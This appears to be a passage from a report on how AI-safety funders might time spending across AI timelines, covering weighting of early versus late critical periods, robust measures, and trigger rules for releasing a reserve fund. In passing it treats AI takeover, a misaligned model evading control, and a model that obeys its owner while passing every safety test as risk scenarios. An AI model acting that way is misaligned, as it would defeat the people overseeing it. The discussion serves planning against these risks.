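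In 2015, "within 20 years" meant by 2035. Someone who now thinks the two periods equally likely would get ratios of 15 and 3 from the same formulas, both favouring the early case. But the other estimates also date from 2015, and the five guesses about the total work ranged from 1.4 to 30.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, published in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, distinguishes when AI arrives from when the most important decisions are made. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15 percent of the importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. It then weights work on the earliest period three times as heavily as work on the middle two, and work on the last period a third as heavily. After rescaling, the shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent.

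This changes the advice to someone considering a two-year master's degree from January 2027 that would make her 40 percent more effective until 2036. Using importance alone, she scores 63 points with the degree and 60 without it, since she gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40 percent on the next 45. With the extra weight on early decisions, she scores roughly 60 with the degree and 87 without it. But the threefold multiplier comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier says it may be totally wrong.

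The same multiplier would also change the foundation's choice. If an early peak counts three times as much, fast spending scores 5.06 and splitting scores 5.03. Fast spending takes the lead at a multiplier of about 2.9. Holding overtakes splitting once a late peak counts more than 2.5 times as much. These multipliers make sense only if the scores leave out leverage. If fast spending gets a 6 partly because the field is unprepared, tripling the weight counts the same advantage twice.

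Flexibility is another reason to plan for early arrival. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a longer one than the reverse, because people who find they have more time can use it to replan. Community building is an exception, since nobody can rush it at the end. The argument also works better for people than for money. A researcher who prepared for 2028 can change subject in 2029, but a foundation that spent its whole fund by 2028 has nothing left to redirect.

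The dates someone should focus on can also depend on how dangerous they think AI is overall. Delaney points out that if the total risk is low, most of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, but if disaster is very likely, the best hope may be that AI arrives late. He weakly favours acting as though AI will arrive around the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will have arrived.

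Arguments for early arrival usually leave out how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Forethought compares this for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It roughly estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a fast, early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by 2045.

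So someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders might not, because a small field would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. A slower takeoff would also give funders more time to pay for research done by AIs while people could still control those AIs.

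Forethought accepts the usual reasons to focus on AI arriving early, which are that this would be riskier and that fewer people are prepared for it. It concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work favouring the short end of that range and funding the long end. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

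If Multiplier's threefold advantage doesn't already include the value of the future, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves an advantage of 2.0 to 2.3, which is below 2.9, so splitting would again be better. Both adjustments are guesses, and the foundation's choice depends on which of them it accepts.

### Measures that might help under every profile

A foundation unsure how much weight to give each risk profile can look for work that is useful under most of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend building institutional abilities, such as technical expertise and the capacity to test models, because these stay useful even if the technology changes. The table shows where five common options help most and where each fails.

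| Measure | Helps most under | Fails under |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Early peak, if the team already exists | Late lock-in, because a model that obeys its owner can pass every safety test |
| Information security | Early peak, while few labs have dangerous models | Long spread, because other developers eventually build similar models |
| Incident reporting | Long spread | Early peak, because few reports arrive before the worst months |
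| Trained people | Late peak | Early peak, because they finish training too late |
| Reserve with written release conditions | Late peak | Long spread, because no trigger clearly fires |

Evaluation is also weaker under a long spread, because tests catch sudden, dangerous abilities better than the gradual harms that Mengesha describes, such as psychological damage to vulnerable people who use a model for months. Information security can do harm under late lock-in, because precautions against theft can also hide what a group inside a lab is doing.

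The list offers little protection against late lock-in. Trained officials and judges could resist an illegal order, and a reserve could pay for legal challenges if the group hasn't frozen the money. Rules on who may command a government's AI systems would help more directly, but they wouldn't do much against a misaligned model.

One objection to robust measures is that they can be weak everywhere. An incident database might be slightly useful under all four profiles without changing any important decision. Suppose a fund full of such projects scored 4 under every profile. Its worst score would equal the split plan's, so a foundation that compared only worst cases would rate the two equally. But the fund's expected value would be only 4, and its largest regret would also be 4, because holding would score 8 under a late peak. A foundation that also checks regret can catch this mistake.

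One could reply that only the portfolio as a whole needs to be robust. Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late AI as an alternative to a single strategy for both. A foundation could fund both a two-year research programme that will be useless after 2030 and a training scheme that no one will complete before then. This works only if its grantmakers accept projects that fail under some profiles, as all five measures in the table do.

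Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing heavily for early AI. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems, and hasty rules can favour large companies over small ones. The argument that too little preparation is worse than too much can justify almost any amount of spending. They still think policies on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing team too soon.

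### Writing a release rule for a reserve

The reserve in a split plan helps only if someone spends it in time. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* is a small example of such a reserve. It holds about $3.2 million and plans to grant less than 1 percent of that each year until "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". Its largest listed grant, $5,393 in September 2025, went to METR, whose measurements could help donors decide when to spend. A committee that includes Phil Trammell decides on grants, but the fund's published strategy includes no measurable trigger or deadline for spending the money.

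Very strict triggers can also fail. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility insured poor countries against outbreaks, but it paid out only if seven conditions held at once. Meenan reports in *The future of pandemic financing* that Covid-19 had met all seven by 17 April 2020, which released $195.84 million. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic five weeks earlier. Even if seven independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding in time, the chance that all seven will is only 48 percent.

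Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argues that the designers had to either accept some false alarms or wait for certainty, and chose to wait. It recommends simpler rules that pay out sooner and more often, even though they would need more money.

A donor can work out how sure to be before releasing a reserve. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good in a real critical period and 1 unit if the donor spends it on a false alarm. If the alarm is false and the donor keeps the dollar, it is worth 5 units, because it may still be useful later. Money left unspent in a real critical period is worth nothing. Releasing the money is better if the chance that the alarm is real is above

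(5 − 1) / (10 + 5 − 1) = 29 percent

This donor should spend even when the alarm is more likely to be false than real.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has more experience with this kind of rule. Its plans for acting before a disaster link a forecast to a clear decision process, agreed activities and money set aside in advance. By November 2025, the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans (CERF, 2025). The Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* describes the two triggers the fund uses for floods in Nepal. The first releases a small share of the money for preparations such as moving supplies, and the second releases most of it.

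An AI safety reserve could copy this design. The percentages and dates below are only an example.

| Stage | Condition | Money released |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | An outside evaluator's central estimate is that AI progress at a leading lab has doubled in speed | 10 percent |
| Main release | The low end of that estimate reaches double, or AI does more than half of the lab's research | The rest, over six months |
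| Deadline | The main release hasn't happened by the end of 2031 | A quarter of the remaining money each year |

METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2x, with a low end of roughly 1.3x, and would already have released the readiness money. The main reserve would stay invested unless AI was doing more than half of the lab's research. The first 10 percent could pay for contracts with AI providers and for experts to review the research the donor hopes to buy.

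Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and none of those milestones changed policy much. People also argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. A committee can handle unexpected evidence better than a formula, but it may keep finding reasons to wait.

One compromise is to release the money by default when a trigger fires, unless at least four members of a five-person committee vote within 14 days to stop the payment. The committee should also be able to release money when no trigger has fired. In November 2024 the UN fund's readiness trigger fired before Typhoon Man-yi reached the Philippines, but the main trigger didn't fire in time for the planned work. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks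 is speeding up post-disaster response* reports that the fund redirected $7 million to the response anyway.

The committee shouldn't depend on a lab's goodwill for its evidence. Labs can redact results, and governments can stop publishing them, so the rule should require a meeting whenever an expected report doesn't appear. Members with large holdings in AI companies should not vote, because releasing a large sum might require selling those companies' shares.

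Donors could also publish their rules. Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs, governments and other organisations would file the actions they plan to take in a crisis, the thresholds for taking them and the resources they have set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. If donors joined, they could see whether everyone was waiting to buy the same AI labour in the same month, and whether any danger had no money set aside for it.

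The deadline in the example protects against a trigger that never fires, which is the likely problem under a long spread. Spending everything on that date would leave nothing for a late peak, so the rule releases the money gradually. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that pays out a quarter of its remaining money each year from 2032 would still have 32 percent of its starting 2032 balance at the start of 2036.
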